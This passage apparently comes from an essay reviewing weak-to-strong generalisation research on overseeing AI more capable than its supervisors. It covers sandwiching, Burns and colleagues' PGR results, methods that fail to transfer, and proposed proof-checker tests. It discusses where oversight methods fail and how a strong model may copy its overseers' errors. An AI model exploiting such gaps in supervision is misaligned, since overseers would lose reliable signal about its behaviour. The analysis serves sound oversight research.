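Sandwiching uses real people, but only with systems that experts can still check. Burns and colleagues experimented with models whose training compute differed by a factor of up to ten million, but a small model stood in for the human overseer. Neither design has a person oversee a system more capable than every expert.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. First, future systems will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they may learn to reproduce their human overseers' mistakes. GPT-4 had no comparable training in imitating small models, and larger student models copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes. Second, GPT-4 had probably read human answers to similar questions, whereas superhuman knowledge won't be available in any text. They partly tested the second concern with a model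 that had learned from images without labels, and it still did better than its weak teacher, an old image classifier.

Extrapolation would be more credible if results at small gaps predicted results at larger ones, but so far the trend depends on the task. With the same teacher, larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks and less of it on chess puzzles. Using models of intermediate size as steps between teacher and student helped a lot in chess, a little on language tasks and not at all on predicting people's preferences.

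The methods that improve recovery don't transfer reliably either. Burns and colleagues rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, which raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 at the largest gap between teacher and student. When Lang and colleagues tried this on the reading questions with GPT-2 as the teacher, the student did worse than its teacher. In 2026 Anthropic reported that two of its researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 with a pair of small models in a week, and that a team of Claude agents then reached 0.97 in five more days. According to The Decoder, the improvement disappeared in production.

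Researchers would also need to show that people make the kinds of mistakes that weak models make. Burns and colleagues suggest having eight-year-olds supervise today's strongest models and checking whether the results are similar. Showing that people and weak models are equally accurate wouldn't be enough, just as it wasn't for AI judges of debates. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) construct two cases in which the weak supervisors have the same average squared error, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. They also prove, for a simple class of learners, that unlabelled data can't always show whether training on weak labels will help or hurt. A small number of correct labels can settle the question.

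Those labels could come from tests that don't depend on the tester's ability. For example, researchers could ask mathematicians to judge AI-written proofs that none of them could have produced. A proof checker would already have confirmed either the claim or its opposite, providing a reliable label, but the mathematicians would not see the result. Researchers could repeat the experiment with stronger and stronger systems to test whether the trend from earlier rounds predicts the next one. Even a steady trend would be much weaker evidence about research plans or political advice, where no checker exists and a bad argument may fool people in other ways.
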